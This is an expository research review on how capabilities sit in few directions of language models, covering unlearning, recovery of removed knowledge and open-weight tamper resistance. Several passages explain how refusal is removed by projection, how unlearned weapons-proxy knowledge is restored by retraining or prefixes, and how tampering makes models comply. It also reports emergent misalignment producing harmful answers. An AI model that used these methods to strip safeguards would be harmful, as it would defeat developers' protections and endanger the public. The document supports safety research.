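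Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters for Qwen-2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three difficult tests. On the competition maths test AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. As with SCALPEL, the rank applies to each matrix separately. The full edit has 448 adapters, each passing on one number per token, and millions of trained parameters.

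An edit can have a large effect without any training. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) changed how unevenly a model's MLP matrices amplify different directions, using one number to control the change throughout the model. Making the amplification more even raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.4% to 55.1% when it had to answer without showing its reasoning. That was the best of nine settings, but with 1,319 questions the gain is too large to be luck. One number can't contain the ability to do school maths, so the unedited model must have had more of that ability than its score reflected.

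### One vector that starts a task

A single vector can also make a model perform a task, even though the vector doesn't contain the procedure for doing it. Language models can often infer a task from examples: after "hot: cold, up: down, big:", they continue with "small". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task to perform. They ran models on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average over prompts with correct examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the most influential heads to make a *function vector*.

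The function vector for GPT-J came from ten of the model's 448 attention heads. Adding it about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. Average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

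Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Vector addition alone couldn't turn every word into its antonym, for example. If adding a vector v to the representation of "hot" produced "cold", adding v to "cold" would have to produce "hot". Adding v twice would then change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Experiments also support the conclusion, since function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, where little of the network remained to carry out the procedure.

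If a model relies on such a vector, removing it could make the model seem unable to find antonyms even though the rest of the mechanism is intact. A low-rank weight edit could have the same effect by weakening the vector or preventing later layers from using it. Adding a function vector for translation to SCALPEL's edited model could test this. If accuracy recovered, the edit probably disrupted the signal to translate rather than the ability to translate.

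However, not every task seems to have such a simple trigger. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied *task vectors*, a related idea from Hendel and colleagues (2023). Task vectors come directly from the residual stream, not from selected heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). Li and colleagues copied the activation just before the answer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this worked well for 12 of 14 simple tasks.

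The two exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 examples, the copied vector restored less than half the accuracy the models achieved with the examples in view. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of more as it reads, in a way that one vector can't convey. They also found that models spread their representation of a task over more tokens when the task involved several steps.

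A linear classifier could identify the task from the activations at almost any point in the prompt, but copying the activations from most other positions did not make the model perform it.

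## What decides whether a capability fits in a few directions?

Removing one or two directions makes some models stop refusing requests, or judge syllogisms no better than chance. No one seems to have removed a model's ability to add this way. The best-supported explanation is that some tasks pass through a stage where the later layers need only one or two numbers. If so, the number of directions depends on how many possible results a task has, not on how much computation it takes. Switches, backups, the shape of features and the design of the tests probably matter too.

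### Narrow passages

Suppose a network computes a result in many steps, but its later layers use only one number, s = u·h. Projecting out u gives every input the same s, so the task fails no matter how many dimensions the earlier steps used. This predicts that a sufficient subspace should be smaller late in the network than early, and that its rank should grow with the number of possible results.

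The first prediction fits what Kean and Boix-Adsera found for logic, where the smallest sufficient rank fell with depth. But the directions were specific to logic for only a few layers. When they kept just the rank-2 logic subspace at layer 26 of Qwen3-8B, the model could again tell English sentences from strings of made-up words. At layer 30 it could also recall words from a list. Both tasks used the answer labels 1 and 2, so by then the two directions probably carried the choice of label. A selective collapse may be possible only between the layer where the model computes the answer and the layer where it converts that answer into a label.

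*Talking Heads* examines low-dimensional channels between individual attention heads in GPT-2 small. Its main example is indirect object identification, where the model has to give the name that appears only once. A "mover" head copies a name from the sentence, and earlier "inhibition" heads keep that head from attending to the repeated name.

Each head writes to the residual stream through a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64. The researchers split this matrix into 64 rank-1 pieces and scored how well each piece W₁ connects to the matrix W₂ that a later head reads with:

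score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if W₁ writes along directions that W₂ reads strongly. One or two pieces of each inhibition head dominated its connection to the mover head. Removing the strongest piece from one head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%.

The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction its strongest piece writes along. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second. Swapping the inhibition signals between prompts with different answers removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the right name, but the model gave the other name in only 35% of cases.

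Longer lists needed more than one direction. In another task, the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. The researchers varied three inhibition directions and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different objects. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up. Choosing the right region for the model raised its accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, its accuracy reached about 51%, which was similar to the unedited model's accuracy with four.

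This fits the second prediction, since choosing among more items took more directions. But the evidence comes from one very small model, and the researchers chose three directions partly because three are easy to plot. No one seems to have varied the number of possible results while keeping the reasoning the same. An experimenter could do this by asking a model which of eight conclusions follows from a syllogism's premises. The smallest sufficient rank should then rise even if the logic gets no harder.

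### Is copying a counterexample?

Not every connection in GPT-2 runs through a low-rank channel. *Talking Heads* found none leading into the induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) seems to contradict this. Wang used the weights of six models to find two directions that many heads share and that carry more information about position than about words. To measure copying, Wang gave each model a block of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and compared its prediction loss on the two blocks. Projecting out the two directions at every layer removed most of the advantage on the repeat. The table compares this with removing the two directions of greatest variance. The loss columns show how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text.

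| Model | Copying lost: Wang's directions | Rise in text loss | Copying lost: highest variance | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8, so the edited Pythia models were probably not much better than random on ordinary text. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on a block and its repeat. The two smallest increases are more interesting, but even a rise of 1.3 means the probability of the right token fell almost fourfold on average. Copying didn't collapse, in the sense used here, in any of the six.

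### Switches and machinery

A few directions can switch a capability on even if the machinery that carries it out is much larger. In GPT-2, a single number selects which name to avoid, but other heads do the copying. Refusal and the function vectors that start a task seem to work in a similar way. If a direction is a switch, adding it should start the behaviour, and removing it should leave the machinery intact, so that something else can still start the behaviour. Researchers have confirmed that adding the direction starts the behaviour for refusal and function vectors. For reading and logic, no one seems to have tried to restart the skill after removing the directions.

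A study of "emergent misalignment" shows how hard it can be to isolate the directions that switch a behavior on. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a cause that was present in Qwen2.5-14B before this fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. For each of four subject areas, the main directions of the differences in activations formed a rank-4 "persona subspace".

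The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of the directions they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, and 90% lay outside one for topic. Judged by these overlaps, the persona looked largely separate from both style and topic.

Adding the subspace to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%. Fine-tuning on bad advice raised it to 27.7%. Projecting out the subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered that share to zero, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But projecting out the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, removed just 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to matter more for learning misalignment than for expressing it.

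These edits weren't selective. The model that trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice in its fine-tuning data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf then tried to separate the disposition from the ability to portray a reckless character on request, by subtracting the portrayal directions from the disposition directions and removing what remained from the weights. The edit reduced portrayal slightly more than misalignment. The selectivity score, which would be positive if the edit mainly reduced misalignment, was −0.23, and its confidence interval included zero.

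Nadaf rightly treats this as a failure to find selectivity, not proof of its absence. The weight edit may also have missed its target, since the directions it used overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. Even so, the study gives a reason not to infer selectivity from geometry. A small overlap between two subspaces shows that the model represents two things differently, but not that later layers use them separately.

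### Where images enter the network

Steinberg and Gal attribute the more selective loss of reading in some vision-language models to the layers at which image features enter, but this seems to conflict with their own late edit to InternVL. The models also differ in their training data, image encoders and language models, any of which could matter. A proper test would train two models that differ only in where image features enter. The explanation also can't account for refusal or logic, which collapse in models that receive only text.

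### Backups and counterweights

A capability might be hard to remove because other parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word. When they disabled a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more, and sometimes late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less.

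The term "self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation comes from a constant opposition that is present all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. Instead of simply deleting the signal from the most important neurons, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). The contribution E of a later component to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

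E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes from other sources, and the slope γ is its fixed response to the signal. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. In these 52, the component counteracted the signal, and did so less as the signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after damage would have put a bend in the line.

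A network can therefore compensate for most of a loss and still lose the skill. Suppose a neuron adds 10λ to the margin between the right and wrong answers, and a later component adds −6λ. Normally λ is 1, so the margin is 4. Setting λ to zero removes the neuron's 10 points but also the 6 points of opposition, so the network seems to have repaired 60% of the damage. Yet the margin is now zero, and the model can't tell the answers apart. The model can still do the task only if it has a second source of information. For example, if the later component also gets 3 points from another source, the margin falls from 7 to 3 and the model still picks the right answer.

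Researchers often seem to find such sources when they disable individual components. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in the one or two most important neurons of each model, and the models' average margin fell by only 53% to 57%. Wang found that disabling the five known induction heads in GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of copying, while disabling a group of 30 heads that included them removed 94.7%. Most of the other 25 heads had little effect on their own.

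The reading experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B suggested that projecting a direction out of the residual stream removes information more thoroughly than disabling components does, but later layers can still rebuild the information if what they need survives elsewhere. Qwen3-8B had 14 layers left after the edit that removed its logic subspace, and its activations probably still contained the premises, but it didn't redo the inference. Perhaps the components that judge validity all come earlier in the network. Moving the edit a few layers earlier would test this, since the model should then recover more of its accuracy if the explanation is right.

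### Features that take more than one direction

Some features, such as the days of the week, form a circle instead of lying along a single direction. If the days are evenly spaced and Sunday lies on the horizontal axis, removing the vertical axis makes Monday indistinguishable from Saturday, Tuesday from Friday, and Wednesday from Thursday. The best guess is still right four times out of seven, compared with one in seven by chance. For most other choices of axis, no two days would coincide exactly.

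A search for a single direction could therefore miss a capability that can be removed along two. But a circle spans only two dimensions, so circular features can't explain why a capability would need hundreds of directions.

Word meanings may need more dimensions than logic. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the activations of Llama-2-7B. They built a single matrix from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. Multiplying the activations by this matrix raised accuracy on some tasks from 47% to 80%, and accuracy remained high when they reduced the matrix's rank from 4,096 to 256. So 256 dimensions are enough, but fewer might be too, and the researchers didn't remove the subspace to see which abilities the model would lose. Still, the narrow-passage explanation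 predicts this contrast with logic, because a word's meaning is one of thousands of possibilities, whereas a verdict has two values.

In some studies, the low rank comes from the method. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for directions that represent a reasoning concept the same way in prose, code and mathematical notation. For each of 18 concepts, they averaged activations over six formats, then took the ten main directions of variation among the averages. Eighteen averages can differ in at most 17 dimensions, so the subspace was bound to be small.

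Yuan and Su then took the contents of these ten directions from one format and inserted them into the same concept in another format. On average, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. The formats could share a representation, but the directions could also matter little, since replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. Removing the ten concept directions changed the model's predictions less than removing five directions that distinguish the formats. Yuan and Su didn't measure accuracy on any reasoning task. Swapping the contents between two different concepts would be more informative, because the answer should then change.

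### Easy tests

Some collapses may reflect the test more than the model. Answers are especially easy to hide when there are only two choices. If every prompt uses the same instruction, as in the logic experiments, the directions may depend on that instruction. With only a few control tasks, damage to other skills can go unnoticed. If the tests explain these collapses, removing the same skill should take more directions, or damage other skills more, when the model has to answer in its own words. Reading text in images is the main exception to this explanation so far, because its answers were open-ended.

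Control tasks can also measure something other than what they are meant to. In an early version of Kean and Boix-Adsera's multi-step deduction task, every false question mentioned a category that didn't appear in the premises, so a model could answer all 800 questions correctly just by checking whether the category appeared there. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one. If Kean and Boix-Adsera hadn't noticed the flaw, they could have mistaken damage to word matching for damage to deduction.

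Whether a capability seems to fit in a few directions also depends on how researchers score an edit. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave models five examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, followed by a new question. They shifted the activation at the last token along three directions in five layers. In three older models, this changed 96% to 100% of the answers, while equally large shifts along three other directions changed 1% to 25%. But changing an answer is much easier than removing the ability to answer correctly. The same directions also separated questions, answers and the punctuation between them, so the shift may have disrupted the model's handling of the format instead of its knowledge of capitals.

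### Larger models and longer reasoning

The effect was smaller in the largest and newest model that Lee and Vijayan edited, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The shift changed 70% of its answers about athletes' sports, 72% about capitals and only 9% about which company makes a product. Size alone probably doesn't explain the smaller effect, since one of the three older models had 20 billion parameters.

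The explanations lead to different predictions for larger models. If redundancy decides how easily a capability can be removed, removal should become harder as models grow, because a larger network has room for more copies of the same information. If narrow passages decide it, the rank should stay about the same, since a verdict on a syllogism has two values in a model of any size. Refusal fits the second prediction, because a single direction controlled it even in a model with 72 billion parameters. No one seems to have published a similar test for reading or logic in models near that size.

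Kean and Boix-Adsera turned off lengthy reasoning to study single inferences. With it on, a model could write down an intermediate conclusion and read it back as ordinary text, which might let it use the result without the blocked direction. But the model would also need the damaged step repeatedly. If each step went right 90% of the time, a chain of ten would succeed only 35% of the time. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

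## Does projecting a capability out delete it?

Projecting out a skill usually stops the network from using it but doesn't delete it. The earlier layers still compute the result, and further training could let that result reach the output another way. No one seems to have measured how quickly reading or logic returns after a projection. The closest evidence comes from attempts to make language models forget dangerous knowledge. Most of that knowledge came back after light retraining.

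### What a projection leaves behind

Experimenters often project a subspace out with extra code while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can restore the capability by running the model without that code. Building the projection into the weights removes uᵀW from each matrix W that writes to the residual stream. This is the row of numbers that set how much W wrote along the removed direction u for each input. But the weights that computed the result before that point are still there.

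Suppose a toy model judges the "if A, then B" arguments, which are valid exactly when a × b = 1. Its early layers compute s = a × b and write it to a two-dimensional residual stream as h = (s, 0.1s), mostly along the first axis. A later layer reads the stream with weights (1, 0.1), so its score for "valid" is 1.01s. Projecting out the first axis leaves h = (0, 0.1s) and reduces the score to 0.01s, which noise from other signals would easily overwhelm.

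Further training can repair this by changing two numbers. If the amount written along the second axis and the weight that reads it both grow from 0.1 to 1, the score is s again, even though the first axis is still missing. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other number, so progress is slow at first and then speeds up. If both had been exactly zero, training could not have changed them, but such numbers are rarely exactly zero in real networks. A model that never had the skill would also have to learn to multiply a by b, which is harder than changing these two numbers.

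### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data, knowledge or skills from a model after training. It began as a response to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their personal data. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but this is rarely affordable. Llama 2 70B, for example, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train (Lizzo and Heck, 2024, *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*). Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights, using a "forget set" of examples of what to remove and a "retain set" of examples of what to keep.

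Safety researchers hoped to use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which stand in for more dangerous material that the researchers left out. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

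They also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. At one chosen layer, training minimises

average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

Here h is the edited model's activation for a token, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token, u is a fixed random unit vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes every activation on hazardous text towards the same long, random vector, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps activations on other text as they were. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that it worked by lengthening the activations, not by giving them a particular direction.

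In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model did much worse than before on the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security. Linear probes trained on the edited model's activations did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. The Center for AI Safety claimed on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "altogether".

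Li and colleagues concede elsewhere in their paper that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes the weights of only three layers. When they trained an edited model on the cybersecurity texts it was meant to forget, its score on cybersecurity questions recovered.

The failure of the probes is only weak evidence that the knowledge was deleted, because probes read activations and the knowledge could still be in the weights. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk". Clearing the junk made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and restored a significant part of its knowledge, but not all of it, so RMU probably also has some deeper effect. Probes can also mislead in the opposite way, since they could still identify a text's language after projections that had changed the language of the answers.

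### Subtracting a task from the weights

RMU adds a disturbance to the activations. Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, is closer to projecting out a skill, because it is meant to find and subtract the part of the weights that a task uses. For each attention matrix W, Lizzo and Heck trained a matrix T of rank at most 16 to perform the task, then replaced W with W − T.

Similar tasks may share directions, so subtracting T to remove one task can damage others. To prevent this, UNLEARN can first project out of T the main directions of a task it should preserve, so that it subtracts only what is specific to the target task. The table shows the results when Lizzo and Heck targeted either GSM8K's school maths problems or plain arithmetic in Llama 2 70B, with and without protecting the other.

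| Target | Other task protected? | School maths | Arithmetic | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.3% | 99.1% | 58.3% |
| School maths | No | 1.7% | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| School maths | Yes | 8.7% | 95.6% | 58.2% |
| Arithmetic | No | 8.7% | 2.8% | 57.8% |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 46.1% | 82.5% | 56.9% |

When school maths was removed and arithmetic protected, the model lost most of its ability to solve word problems but could still do sums. Trying to remove arithmetic while protecting school maths left most of the arithmetic intact. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the subspace for arithmetic lies inside the one for school maths. In any case, no edit could remove arithmetic and spare word problems that depend on it.

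Without protection, arithmetic almost disappeared, while scores for reading comprehension, sentiment and general knowledge barely moved. The loss looks limited to arithmetic and whatever needs it, but the edit changed the attention matrices throughout the network, so it was far larger than projecting out a few directions. The edit to each matrix could have a very low rank, at least for other tasks. When the target was answering questions about stories, the score fell from 77.8% to 13.5% at rank 16 and to 16.7% at rank 1.

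It isn't obvious why UNLEARN works. Subtracting T from W deletes T only if W contains it; otherwise the edit adds −T, a new disturbance. Lizzo and Heck found T by setting aside the pretrained weights and training a randomly initialised network on the task, one layer at a time. Since rotating the residual stream gives an equivalent model, there is no particular reason for a newly trained network to use the same directions as the pretrained one. The selective results are therefore surprising, and someone should try to reproduce them. Lizzo and Heck also don't report how quickly the lost skills return with further training, so we can't tell from their results whether the skills were deleted or only blocked.

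### How much comes back?

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried to recover the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed in Zephyr. The original model scored 64.4% and the edited one 29.9%. Lightly retraining the edited model on text that didn't contain the tested knowledge raised its score to 61.6%. Projecting out one direction per layer instead raised it to 64.7%, without changing any weights. RMU therefore seems to have added something that a projection can remove, much as projection removes refusal.

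A second unlearning method was harder to undo, though it also damaged general knowledge more. The model's score rose from 29.5% to 52.7% after the same retraining and to 45.1% after projection. Łucki and colleagues also trained a model to refuse hazardous questions. Retraining raised that model's score from 27.9% to 57.0%, so by this measure RMU protected the knowledge no better than refusal training did.

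Retraining can also teach a model the answers again, so recovered accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model had kept them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They chose facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining facts went up, the model must still have contained them.

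One study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, although this ratio slightly overstates how much because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original scored 70% on four-option questions, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

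The results differed for made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before the unlearning. RMU still left most of these recoverable, but with the other two methods the ratio was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a ratio that low is hardly better than the 31.2% that retraining achieved in a model that had never seen them. Those two methods may have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are superficial and easy to reverse. If so, tests that use them make unlearning look more effective than it is.

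In another experiment, they deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Because the early layers were frozen, the facts must have survived there, as a skill does when an experimenter projects out its result later in the network. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as for birthdays they had never tried to unlearn.

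Later evaluations mostly had similar results. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, lowering its score on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge by altering each model's weights or activations. For seven methods, the best attempt raised the score to between 57% and 71%. The eighth model reached only 36%, but it was barely fluent, so the unlearning had probably damaged much more than its knowledge of biology. Some of the retraining used biology papers from the forget set, so part of the recovery may have been new learning.

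New learning can't explain all such recoveries. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless text brings back forgotten content more readily when the text resembles that content in sentence structure than when it covers the same topic. Sentence structure doesn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have kept them.

There is some evidence that deletion is possible. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) compared 12 methods for making a model forget a class of inputs and found that most only suppressed the class, leaving its intermediate representations in place. But the paper's restoration test recovered nothing after a method that resets whole layers.

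### How fast would a model learn it for the first time?

A model can relearn almost anything with enough data, so recovery alone doesn't prove that a skill was still there. The useful comparison is

relearning ratio = cost of relearning after removal / cost of learning in a model that never had the skill

where the cost could be the number of examples or training steps, and the two models are otherwise as similar as possible. A ratio near 1 suggests that the removal left nothing useful behind, while a ratio near 0 suggests that it only blocked the skill.

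Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically and, judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

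The formerly bilingual model then learned Korean much faster than the oracle did. The same happened when the skill to forget was multiplication and division and the oracle had seen only addition and subtraction. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned the missing skill about as slowly as the oracle. All three models behaved alike before the final training, so the faster learning must have come from what the original weights retained.

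This is strong evidence that passing a behavioural test can't establish that a capability was deleted, even when the network behaves almost exactly like one trained without the skill. It bears directly on projection, which changes far less of a network than training on all of its outputs does. But the models were very small, and the comparison is much harder for a large model because it requires training a second one without the skill.

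The ratio can also mislead. A removal method might make the model hard to train in general, so relearning is slow even though the knowledge is still there. Lee and colleagues partly guard against this by trying several learning rates and reporting the one that restores the skill fastest. Deeb and Roger point out that fast relearning is weak evidence of retained knowledge without a baseline. A model that can add might learn to subtract quickly even if it had never done so before.

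Under one stricter definition, a single fact is deleted only if the mutual information between the final weights and that fact is zero. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had included that date. If an unlearning method fully removes the date, the weights it produces should not differ predictably between the two cases.

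By this definition, an edit that leaves a model guessing between two answers is closer to deletion than one that makes it always pick the wrong answer, as Fu and colleagues' edit for mathematical computation may have done. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found a similar problem in methods that only make a model worse at predicting the forgotten text. These methods made the text less likely than it was for a model that had never trained on it. Methods that returned the model to its earlier predictions ended up about twice as close to the never-trained model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

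Matching a model retrained without the data is harder than leaving no trace of the data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves this for a toy model that can solve its task with either a simple linear shortcut or a more complicated feature. Deleting even a tiny part of the training data can make a retrained model learn a feature the original never had. A projection can't reproduce this because it can only take something away. For dangerous knowledge, though, leaving no trace would be enough.

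Deeb and Roger's test doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising some problems improves performance on others even in a model that has never learned the skill. For reading, logic or arithmetic, the relearning ratio is probably the best available measure. An experimenter could train two small transformers, one with syllogisms in its training data and one without. They could then modify the first so that it always projects out the verdict direction, teach syllogisms to both, and compare how many examples each needs. If the direction only carries the verdict to the output, the first model should need far fewer examples.

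### When blocking access is enough

Suppressing a capability can be enough, even if retraining would restore it. For example, someone who holds a misleading sign in front of a robot can change what its camera records but not its model's weights. Projecting out three directions per layer protects against this attack if it stops the model from reading the sign.

The same argument applies to a hosted model, which users can reach only through the provider's servers. Li and colleagues intended RMU mainly for this setting. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could undo the unlearning, but the provider can apply RMU again before deploying the customer's version. Blocking can be preferable to deletion, because the provider can keep the original model for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

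Some of the recovery results support this view. When Che and colleagues used only prompts, their best attempts raised the eight unlearned models' biology scores to between 27% and 39%. For most of the models, they reached much higher scores by altering the model itself. But Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% by adding text in front of the questions. Finding that text required access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted model normally lack.

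Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that dangerous information be hard enough to reach. But they object that it is difficult to test whether any prompt could reach it, and earlier evaluations that tried only some of the possible attacks overestimated how safe the models were.

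## What follows for tamper resistance?

Blocking a capability may no longer be enough once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can edit or retrain a copy and no one can recall the copies. Tamper resistance is the amount of data, compute and expertise needed to undo a safeguard or restore a removed capability. Some people undo safeguards on purpose, while others do so by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless task.

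The results on projection raise two worries about published models. If refusal depends on a few directions, someone can switch it off with little effort. Someone may also be able to easily restore a dangerous skill that a developer removed by projecting out a few directions.

Neither problem follows from low rank alone. Switching off refusal gives a user dangerous knowledge only if the model has that knowledge. A low-rank removal can also be permanent. If one rank-1 piece of a weight matrix turns "founding of the World Health Organization" into "1948", and nothing else in the network contains the date, subtracting that piece deletes the fact. But the unlearning experiments showed that edits changing far more of a network can leave the knowledge in place. The number of directions affects how easy it is to find an edit, but what someone gains by undoing a safeguard depends mainly on what the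 weights still contain.

### How well do current safeguards hold?

In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks on weights or activations. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little general knowledge. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

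They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no more resistant in a preliminary test.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though much less than deliberate attacks did. The ordinary chat version of Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. One hardened version averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning but still 0.85 after deliberate attacks, so resistance to accidental weakening is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

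Fine-tuning doesn't target a refusal direction, so it might well also remove a refusal mechanism spread across a hundred directions. The low rank of refusal explains why projection can remove it, but it can't be the whole reason safeguards are fragile.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse. The paper also reports that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models don't include any tampering tests.

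### Spreading refusal over more directions

Refusal may end up along one direction because most refusals start with the same words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* examines this in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. When training makes "I" more likely as the first word of a refusal, it pushes the final activation towards the output vector for "I". If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every example pushes in roughly the same direction.

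The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix:

stable rank = sum of squared singular values / largest squared singular value

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction, and n if they are spread evenly over n directions. For a matrix that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. If 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.33. If the refusals are split equally among 16 first words, it is 16.

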